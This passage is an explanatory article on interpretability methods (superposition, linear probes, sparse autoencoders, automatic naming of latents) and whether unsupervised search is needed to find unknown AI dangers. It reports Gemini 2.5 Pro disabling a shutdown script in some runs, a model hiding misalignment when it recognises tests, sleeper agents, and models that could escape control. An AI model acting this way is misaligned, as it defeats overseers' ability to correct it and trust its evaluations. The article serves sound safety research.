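# Unsupervised and supervised discovery of features in neural networks

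## Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

Feature discovery is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look inside a network for traces of concepts that a person could put into words, such as "this text is in Korean" or "this sentence is a lie". AI safety researchers want to know whether a language model is deceiving its users or has recognised that somebody is testing it, and they want to check this without relying on what the model writes, which may be misleading.

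In supervised search, a researcher first names a concept, then collects examples with and without it and looks for an internal pattern that separates them, usually with a linear probe. In unsupervised discovery, the researcher runs an algorithm, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a large amount of unlabelled data from inside the network. The algorithm returns a list of candidate patterns, which the researcher then tries to interpret. Both methods are based on the same picture of how a network stores information.

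### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*, which the next layer takes as input. In current models an activation has thousands of numbers, so it can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each number in the list is called a neuron.

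Most neurons in language models are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to more than one concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another, in an image classifier, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Brains also have polysemantic neurons, such as the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026).

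Most work in the field therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. If concepts with directions d1, d2, d3 and so on are present at strengths s1, s2, s3, the activation is roughly s1·d1 + s2·d2 + s3·d3 and so on. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the case for this. In older systems that represent each word as a list of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Also, most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a nonlinear representation would take several layers to decode. The hypothesis remains unproven, and some concepts have a more complicated shape than a single line.

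A *feature* is a direction or other pattern in activations that tracks a concept, though the word has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but decided against it because a network that predicts how proteins fold might track a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described.

### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. A network can use these directions to store more concepts, though the presence of one concept then slightly shifts the readings for its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues call this storage scheme superposition and the shifts interference. Superposition would lead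 directly to polysemantic neurons, since with more directions than neurons, most neurons must take part in several. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) call superposition one hypothesised cause of polysemanticity, which is a suitably cautious claim.

To observe superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and then recover it. One network had five features of unequal importance and two numbers to hold them. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

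The reason lies in a trade-off that they could write down. Let W_i be the direction for feature i and I_i its importance. For a purely linear network the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) behaves like

Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ I_j (W_j · W_i)²,

with the second sum over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second rises when their directions overlap, and for a linear network it always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. Adding a ReLU, the standard operation that replaces every negative number by zero, changes this. If two directions point partly away from each other, the interference is negative, the ReLU removes it, and the overlap costs nothing as long as only one of the two features is present. So superposition pays when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

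These were toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have since proved results for a simplified case in which each of n concepts is either present or absent. If the concepts' directions are spread as evenly as possible in d dimensions, a single ReLU step can identify exactly which concepts are present, for any combination of up to order √d concepts. If the concepts occur at random, the step can do this with high probability for up to order d / log n concepts.

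### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes for studying image classifiers and compared them to thermometers. The procedure has changed little since. The researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records the activation x at one layer, and fits a small classifier to the recorded activations without altering the network. For a single concept, the classifier computes a weighted sum w·x + b and turns it into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)). Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones. Every local minimum of this loss is also a global minimum. The fitted weights w give a direction in the layer's activation space.

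Later layers of a network cannot contain more information about an image than earlier ones, but they can put that information into a form that a weighted sum can read. This is why the error of Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Probes also did well on a small network for handwritten digits before it was trained, where passing the image through layers of random weights reduced the error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe therefore shows that a concept is readable at that layer, but does not by itself show that the network learned the concept or uses it.

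The *difference of means* is an even simpler way to get a direction. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer it to logistic regression for some purposes. If a second concept also varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the one sought, logistic regression will tilt its own direction to cancel the interference. This makes it a good classifier but a poor estimate of the concept's direction. In experiments on true and false statements with the LLaMA-2 language models, difference-of-means probes classified about as well as the alternatives, and their directions influenced the model's output more when the researchers intervened on them.

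*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change what it does. The best-known example is a chatbot from Anthropic that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its answers.

Marks and Tegmark's data also show why a probe needs an *out-of-distribution test*, a test on examples that differ in kind from the ones used in training. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, the truth of statements like "The city of Paris is in France" correlates at 0.85 with how probable the model finds the text. A probe that detected probable text instead of truth would therefore pass a test on new statements of the same form. When the word "not" is added, the correlation becomes −0.63, because France is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", and it now makes the statement false. Earlier truth probes did break down on negated sentences. *Building Production-Ready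 Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, still describes shifts between training data and use as an unsolved problem, both for probes and for language models used as classifiers.

Results of such tests are often reported as an *AUROC* (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC means little without a baseline, the score of a simpler method on the same task. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models and compared them with a classifier that saw only the text of the request. On XSTest, a set of prompts whose safe examples deliberately contain alarming words, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher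 than the classifier's. On prompts from a different collection, OR-Bench, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were benign, which shows that they were partly detecting harmful-sounding language.

### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate list of numbers. In its classic use, compression, this list is shorter than the input. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the list is longer than the input, but only a few of its entries may be nonzero at a time. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the intuition in *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for, that all the text on the internet spans an enormous number of concepts, but any one sentence contains very few.

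In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their starting point, the SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is an activation from the language model, z is the long sparse list, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. The columns of W_dec form a dictionary of directions. Each entry of the dictionary is a *latent*, and the matching number in z gives the amount of it in the present activation. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

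‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a large collection of activations. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the rebuilding and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the entries of z. The number λ, which the researcher picks, sets the exchange rate between them. With λ at zero the SAE could copy its input without separating anything, as Shu, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025); with λ too high it throws information away. There is also a loophole. Halving every number in z and doubling the length of every dictionary entry leaves x̂ unchanged and halves the penalty. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, close it by multiplying each entry of z by the length of its direction before adding up.

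The penalty shrinks the entries of z that should be large as well as those that should be zero. Gao and colleagues replace it with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and they train on reconstruction error alone. This fixes the number of active latents at k and stops the shrinking. In their tests, TopK also gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity, and the advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

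The dictionaries have become very large. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A year later, Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. SAEs are attractive because their training objective doesn't specify any concepts. However, a latent need not correspond to a concept, and SAEs have well-documented flaws, such as scattering one concept over several latents.

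### A worked example

Two neurons and three concepts are enough to show both methods at work. Let the concepts lie along

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87),

three arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart (0.87 is √3/2, rounded). Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same arrows to store red, green and blue in two numbers. Every example contains exactly one concept, at strength 2, and the three are equally common. The activations are then (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73). Neither neuron belongs to a concept: the horizontal one changes with all three, and the vertical one is positive for concept 2 and negative for concept 3.

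Suppose a researcher has labels for concept 1. The positive examples average (2, 0), and the negative ones average (−1, 0) because the vertical parts of concepts 2 and 3 cancel. The difference of means is (2, 0) − (−1, 0) = (3, 0), which points exactly along d1. Its dot product with each activation is 6 when concept 1 is present and −3 when it is absent, so the AUROC is 1. But because concepts 2 and 3 both score −3, the researcher could not tell from the scores that the negative examples contain two different concepts. Finding either one would take new labels from somebody who had already thought of it.

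The difference of means depends on which negatives the researcher collected. If concept 2 were three times as common as concept 3, the negatives would average (−1, 0.87) and the difference of means would be (3, −0.87), about 16 degrees off d1, though it would separate the examples perfectly. Logistic regression would still give d1, because on data like these it converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which does not depend on how often each concept occurs. So the difference of means has a weakness like the one Marks and Tegmark found in logistic regression.

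A sparse autoencoder uses the same activations without labels. Suppose its dictionary holds d1, d2 and d3, and its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each entry and applies a ReLU, with b_pre and b_enc set to zero. For (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so z is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns 2·d1 = (2, 0). By symmetry, the autoencoder also reconstructs the other two examples exactly.

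The penalty on z would lead training to these directions. A dictionary of the plain axes (right, left, up and down) could also rebuild (−1, 1.73), but it would need 1 unit of "left" and 1.73 of "up", a total of 2.73, while d2 needs only 2. No dictionary of unit-length entries can do it with a smaller total than 2, because steps that add up to less than 2 cannot reach a point at distance 2. The penalty also causes shrinking here. With λ = 0.2, the loss for the activation (2, 0) is lowest when the amount of d1 is 1.9, since a small rebuilding error adds less to the loss than the last tenth of a unit would. TopK with k = 1 would give the full 2.

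So without labels, the SAE can recover all three concepts, while the probe recovered one. The SAE's latents are only numbered ("latent 1, latent 2, latent 3"), so someone still has to look at the examples that activate each one to identify its concept.

Everything so far relied on the concepts turning up one at a time. The last two rows of the table drop that condition.

| Concepts present | Activation x | Probe score | Latents z | Rebuilt x̂ |
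|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 6 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2, at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −3 | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| 3, at strength 2 | (−1, −1.73) | −3 | (0, 0, 2) | (−1, −1.73) |
| 1 and 2, at strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| 1, 2 and 3, at strength 1 each | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When concepts 1 and 2 occur together, each lowers the other's reading by a half, so the SAE recovers only half of each. The probe does no better, since its score of 1.5 is midway between 6 and −3. Both concepts could still be recovered in this case, because only one combination of at most two arrows adds up to (0.5, 0.87). A slower search would find that combination, but the SAE's single-step encoder does not. When all three concepts are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and no method could recover anything. Ivanitskiy and colleagues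 make the same point with colours, using an example in which a dark red and a medium salmon have identical coordinates.

### Naming the latents

The obvious way to find out what a latent stands for is to read the texts that activate it most. For one of the 34 million latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, the top texts all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers use a language model instead, which is called *automatic interpretation*. OpenAI established the method in 2023, using GPT-4 to read the texts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that the research group EleutherAI cut the cost roughly 150-fold in 2024.

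Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the cheaper EleutherAI version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they show a language model 40 passages that activate it, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description. To test the description, they give it to a language model that hasn't seen those passages, which decides which of a set of new passages activate the latent ("detection") or whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate it ("fuzzing"). They estimate that describing a million latents this way would cost about $200. Some researchers use different models to write and test the descriptions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model writes the description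 and a model from another developer uses it to predict the latent's activity on held-out text, scored by AUROC. The two models then swap roles.

A description that scores well can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but received a high score for the description "stop", which covers every true case and many false ones. The quality of a description also depends on which passages the model writing it sees. Paulo and colleagues found that the passages that activate a latent most strongly lead to names that are too narrow, while a sample from the whole range of activations sometimes leads to names that are too broad. They also found a latent with no simple description in terms of the text that activates it, although activating it made the model write words related to reputation. Some scoring tests can be passed without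 reading the description at all. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) took stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents, and applied a rule that ignores the description and counts the marked tokens. Given the number of marks on the negative passages, the rule reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the description. The level of a score is therefore weak evidence that a name is right, though Chen did not show that rankings of latents based on these scores are wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a name as a hypothesis and would like to see tests of whether it distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

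### Where human guidance enters

People can guide the process of getting from raw activations to a finding such as "this model represents deception here" by labeling the training data, choosing among latents, and naming them. A method is called "unsupervised" if it trains without labels, even if people then choose and name the latents.

| Method | Labels in training | Choice among latents | Name |
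|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | None to make | Fixed in advance |
| SAE trained with concept labels | Yes | Settled by the training | Fixed in advance |
| SAE, latent picked by a labelled test | No | By labels | Taken from the test |
| SAE, latents described automatically | No | By a rule or a reader's judgement | Written by a language model |

Even in training, the distinction between supervised and unsupervised methods does not exactly match the one between probes and SAEs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) covers ordinary TopK SAEs alongside "supervised SAEs", whose loss has an extra term tying particular latents to known concepts, such as a given word being the subject of the sentence. Both kinds reconstructed the activations well, and the supervised ones matched the known concepts better. Contrast-consistent search, a probing method, finds a direction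 for truth without labels for which statements are true, and its inventors call it unsupervised. But it needs pairs of statements with opposite truth values, and whoever writes the pairs has already chosen truth as the concept to look for, so it counts as supervised search under the definition used here. Among the newer tools that describe an activation in sentences, natural language autoencoders train without concept labels, while activation oracles train on labelled examples.

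The choice among latents is easy to overlook because it happens after the SAE is trained. To check whether their SAEs contained expected features, Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled binary tasks, fitted a one-variable probe to every latent for each task, and kept the latent that performed best. They therefore used labels to select latents from a dictionary learned without labels. Peng and colleagues describe a similar steering benchmark, in which experimenters find the latent that best predicts a given concept and then increase its activation. In the worked example, a single labelled case of concept 1 would be enough to select latent 1 out of three. With 16 million latents, the quality of the labels and the selection rule matter much more. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose experiments that combine the same dictionaries with different selection rules, labelled and unlabelled, because a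 gain attributed to the dictionary may come from the selection.

Labels at this stage can record an outcome instead of naming a concept. Peng and colleagues give the example of news headlines labeled with how much engagement each one got. A researcher can find which latents predict engagement and then identify the concepts they represent, and "surprise" might be one of them. For safety work, the equivalent labels could record when a model misbehaved, without requiring any theory of why.

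Searching for latents by their descriptions also introduces guidance, though less visibly. Someone who searches a list of automatic descriptions for the word "deception" has chosen the concept in advance, regardless of how the dictionary was learned, and will miss any latent that tracks deception if its description doesn't use that word.

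## The argument that unknown dangers require unsupervised search

Someone who searches a model for a named concept will find that concept or nothing. If a model is dangerous in a way that nobody has named, supervised search will miss the danger, and several researchers see this as the main reason to develop unsupervised methods. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can list in advance every dangerous behaviour that a future model might have.
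2. Supervised search needs a description of the behaviour, or examples of it.
3. Unsupervised discovery needs neither, and it produces a list of what the model represents.
4. So making models safe requires unsupervised discovery.

The argument goes back at least to 2021, when Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah wrote *Interpretability*, part of a call for research proposals for the funder Open Philanthropy. *Interpretability* separates known safety problems from unknown ones. Developers can anticipate a known problem or see it in the model's behaviour, so testing will catch it and human feedback will probably fix it. Olah saw no comparable plan for "the things we didn't think to test for". Engineers find such problems in ordinary software by reading the code. Olah hoped researchers could learn to read neural networks in the same way, and asked for methods that make no prior assumptions about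 what a network computes.

His evidence came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Most work on bias in machine learning looked at a few categories such as race and gender. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons also found ones related to mental health, physical disability, pregnancy and parental status.

### Enumerative safety

The third step grew into a more ambitious plan called *enumerative safety*. Huben and colleagues trace this plan to Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition. They describe the plan as a dream of using a complete list of a model's features to explain the model and thereby guarantee that it will not do dangerous things such as deceive people.

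A complete list of a model's features could cover inputs nobody has tested. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) points out that safety claims like "this model will never lie" are about every possible input, while machine learning normally deals with averages over a known range of inputs. If all of a model's behaviour is built from a finite set of features, an auditor who has the whole set could, in principle, check it for features involved in lying. In a network with one concept per neuron, the auditor could simply check each neuron. Superposition rules that out, so the plan needs a method such as an SAE to find the features. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and gave it a significant chance of not working.

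Olah's second argument against starting from a named concept is that the search can seem to succeed when the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a researcher looks for a dog-head detector in an image classifier. One layer before the real detector, the network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog's head very accurately, so a linear probe on that layer will seem to find a dog-head detector even though the layer may not have one. This may not matter if the probe is used only as a simple alarm, since it still goes off when there is a dog. It does matter if the snout and fur ever appear without the head, or if someone wants to know what the network is computing.

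The plan seemed closer in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues found features related to unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and dangerous information in the SAE they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They cautioned that the mere existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's opinion of how dangerous models are, and they had not shown that any of the features were useful for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was still hopeful in 2025. He wrote that looking inside models might allow developers to "systematically block all jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and to work out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

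### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

By then, simple methods had beaten SAEs at detecting and steering named concepts in several large comparisons. Peng and colleagues, in their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that these results are weak evidence about discovery. In all the tasks where SAEs lost, the concept was an *input*, meaning that the experimenter specified "basketball player" or "sycophancy" and the method had to detect, produce or remove it. In the tasks where SAEs did well, such as finding what makes people click on a headline, the concept was an *output* that the method had to find.

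They give reasons to expect this pattern. An SAE's reconstruction of an activation contains less information than the activation itself, so a classifier that uses the SAE is at a disadvantage. In steering, an alternative to the SAE is to prompt the model, and developers have trained language models to follow instructions. But neither a probe nor a prompt will produce a list of concepts that meet some condition.

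In one of their examples, a model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and further experiments confirmed it. To find this plan with a probe, a researcher would have had to guess the word "rabbit" in advance.

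Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown when the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question, even if the concept itself, such as "rabbit", is familiar. Olah's findings in CLIP also fit this definition. Pregnancy is a familiar concept, but researchers hadn't known that the model had a neuron for it.

SAE latents can be unreliable. A latent for protest, for instance, may not activate on many headlines about protests. Peng and colleagues argue that this does less harm in discovery than in detection. Once a researcher has used the SAE to find a candidate concept, they can label the data for it directly and test whether it predicts clicks, without using the activations. A bad candidate will fail this test. Detection and steering have no such second stage, so every error in the latent becomes an error in the result.

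Checking an SAE's suggested concepts afterwards works well for headlines but less well for safety. The check removes concepts the SAE should not have suggested, but it cannot recover the ones it missed. A social scientist who misses a concept loses a possible paper, but for someone trying to rule out an unforeseen danger, the missed concept could be the danger itself. The check also needs outcomes to test against. Headlines come with a record of clicks, but a model that has not yet misbehaved has no record of misbehaviour for a suspicious latent to predict.

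Peng and colleagues concede that their argument gives no reason to put more effort into SAEs if the most important problems, such as steering, are thought to involve known concepts. They also concede that the line between known and unknown concepts may be less sharp than they draw it, because some recent SAE methods also do well on known concepts, especially when cost is taken into account.

### Are the dangers unknown?

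Deception, the behaviour that safety researchers discuss most, is not unknown in either sense, since it has a name and plenty of human examples. But nobody knows how it will look inside a model that doesn't exist yet. Olah's 2021 text describes a further problem, which is that a model might understand how its training works, behave well until training is over, and then pursue other goals. Developers can foresee this and still fail to catch it by testing.

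A probe could fail here. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, December 2025) gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit thoughts like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

It is less clear that an SAE would do better. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's point that a model that behaves well only because it is being watched need not be thinking about deception at the time, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for what to do in a jungle. The model may have concluded that doing what its overseers want is a good way to gain influence. If the model isn't representing deception, neither an SAE nor a probe can find it.

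The first step of the argument is true, but it covers less of what people worry about than it seems to. In a 2025 discussion of Google DeepMind's SAE experiments, Samuel Marks, the first author of *The Geometry of Truth*, guessed that about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated. He expected most of the value to come from known problems for which researchers can't get the right data.

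### Is a description enough?

The second step is that supervised search needs a description or examples. Often the description is enough, because a language model can write the examples. The makers of one benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss started with 500 concepts and used a language model to generate texts with and without each one. A language model can even supply the descriptions. Peng and colleagues mention *concept bottleneck models*, which make their predictions through a fixed set of named concepts. Experts used to choose the concepts, but in some recent work a language model proposes them.

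Using a language model to generate training data for supervised probes blurs the contrast between supervised and unsupervised search. If a language model writes ten thousand descriptions of possible dangers, with examples of each, the resulting probes will cover many dangers that no human thought of. They will still cover only the dangers in those descriptions, whereas an SAE's dictionary comes from the activations of the model under investigation.

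Supervised methods sometimes need very few examples. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

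In other cases, developers can describe a problem but cannot easily get usable examples of it. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (Marks, 2025) gives several such cases. Suppose all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier trained on them may learn to tell the hospitals apart. The developer can describe this problem exactly, but getting X-rays of both sick and healthy patients from each hospital might require moving sick patients between them. Or suppose a model would try to escape its developer's control only if it had a real chance to do so. Every fake chance that the developer can build may contain some sign that it is fake. The model would then behave identically to an honest one on all the available data, and no labelled set could separate them.

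Marks and his colleagues tried a small version of the X-ray problem. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to tell them apart by gender. Their method, SHIFT, breaks the classifier's activations into features, lets a person pick out the ones related to gender, and removes them. The classifier then got professions right, although the researchers had never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor.

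Gender is a very well-known concept, but the unsupervised features provided a way to isolate it without labelled examples. This is an argument for unsupervised methods that does not depend on unknown dangers.

The evidence for this argument is still thin. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which Marks takes as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought. Another participant in the same discussion doubted the problem would come up in practice if developers put as much effort into making data as into interpretability. The DeepMind team is less optimistic about data, at least for evaluation awareness, where they expect realistic examples to be very hard to build in the long term.

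### Completeness and choice

A list of features must be complete to give a guarantee, and SAEs are far from producing a complete one. In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that SAEs had worked much better than he expected and that enumerative safety might be achievable after all. But he noted that an SAE that accounts for only 65% of the variance in a model's activations reproduces a much weaker model. He also predicted that an SAE would miss the deception feature in a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a certain trigger, if researchers trained the SAE on text without the trigger. The feature would never be active while the SAE was learning.

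Many researchers no longer ask for a guarantee. In a 2025 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Nanda discussed moving away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering models. The host, Rob Wiblin, summed up the new aim as catching 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. Marks had never expected much from completeness. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

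An incomplete list of features can still reveal a danger that nobody was looking for, but it can't rule out others. Ruling out other dangers was the part of enumerative safety that went beyond ordinary testing.

Somebody also has to pick out the dangerous latents. When there are millions of them, a language model or a rule has to make the first selection, and somebody has to tell it what to look for. Gao and colleagues, for example, searched for safety-relevant latents in an SAE for GPT-2, a small early language model. They wrote a prompt, chose "positive" and "negative" next words, and ranked the latents by how much each contributed to the model's preference for one set of words over the other. The top of the ranking quickly led them to latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children, but they had to choose the words first.

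If a language model does the whole job, people have to trust its results. Olah was uneasy about using AI to audit the safety of AI because it isn't obvious why they should.

Charbel-Raphaël's deeper objection is that features are not dangerous individually. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. Even a harmless model needs a concept of lying to understand a detective novel. He compares features to atoms, whose individual properties are little guide to whether the thing they make up is dangerous. Hacking and situational awareness are abilities of the whole system, built from mostly harmless parts, such as knowing the date.

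This objection is strong against a plan to go through the dictionary and remove the bad entries, but weaker against a plan to examine when the entries are active. A deception latent is no cause for concern if it is active while the model summarises a spy thriller, but it deserves a closer look if it is active while the model reports its own test results. Templeton and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers study when the safety-relevant features activate and which computations they take part in. Examining when latents are active requires many more observations than reading a list, and it depends on the latents being labelled correctly.

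### Other ways to discover

Even if safety requires discovering unknown problems, that doesn't mean it requires SAEs. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a terminal and had been told that it would be shut down before it could finish. In some runs it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that the reasoning was confused about whether finishing the task or shutting down came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They didn't need to look at any activations, and they now describe reading a model's reasoning as a fantastic way to come up with unexpected hypotheses.

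That works only while the reasoning is readable and honest. Marks warns that future models may reason in a form people can't read, and he counts this among the problems where interpretability could do something other methods can't.

Marks draws different conclusions from two cases in which a simple method matched an SAE. In an exercise where teams had to find a model's hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute for the SAE. He thinks this suggests that interpretability in general is less necessary than people thought. In other work, linear probes found misleading patterns in a dataset that SAEs had also found. In his view, this only shifts credit from one method that uses a model's activations to another. He also argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that hold up better on new kinds of data, so when SAE-based classifiers fail at this,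 the failure is weak evidence about whether the SAE found the model's concepts.

Researchers disagree about whether to judge the field by such comparisons at all. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a DeepMind team, recommends choosing a concrete task, trying the easiest methods first, and developing something more complicated only if those fail. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply, objects that only research that beats the baseline will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. But the DeepMind team does count understanding as a result if it leads to a falsifiable prediction, which seems a reasonable requirement for safety work.

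### Discovery followed by a probe

The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that once there is a clear thing to study, a researcher does better to build a dataset. This suggests using the two approaches in turn. An SAE or another method finds an unexpected concept. A researcher then describes it, collects or generates examples with and without it, and trains a probe. After that, the probe monitors for the concept, and the SAE is no longer needed for it.

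Something like this happened in the project that led DeepMind to cut back its work on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) were training classifiers to recognise harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. The classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes. But by examining the latents these classifiers relied on, the researchers found spurious correlations in their dataset, meaning accidental patterns that predicted the label. They cleaned up the data, which may have stopped the linear probes from learning the same patterns. They say they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

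In another project, two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team were using SAEs to study why models make things up. They found latents that seemed to track whether the model knew any facts about a person or thing. When they tested this by steering, the model either invented answers where it would have said "I don't know" or said "I don't know" to simple questions, depending on the latent. Nobody had set out to look for this concept, but now that it has been identified, anyone can train a probe for it using a list of famous and invented people.

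If discovery works like this, the fourth step of the argument supports only a weaker conclusion. Safety may require unsupervised search at certain moments, for instance when a developer has a new model or can't explain something a model did, with supervised methods such as probes used for daily monitoring. The compute that SAEs require is then easier to justify, because nobody has to run one on every conversation. But each probe covers only the concept that somebody specified, and its examples may be narrower than what the SAE found. A new model may also have new problems, so developers would have to repeat the search, and they can't tell from the probes alone when to do so.

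## What can be identified without labels

An unsupervised search can reveal an unexpected danger only if it returns features the model has. Unlabelled activations don't guarantee this, because many sets of features may explain them equally well. A method has to make assumptions to choose between those sets, and if the assumptions are wrong, it may return features the model doesn't have.

### An impossibility theorem

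A picture of a chair depends on factors such as the chair's shape, its colour and the camera angle. In a *disentangled* representation, each factor has its own number, so changing the angle changes only one number. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that, without further assumptions, no method is guaranteed to find such a representation from the images alone.

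Two factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each following the standard bell curve, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

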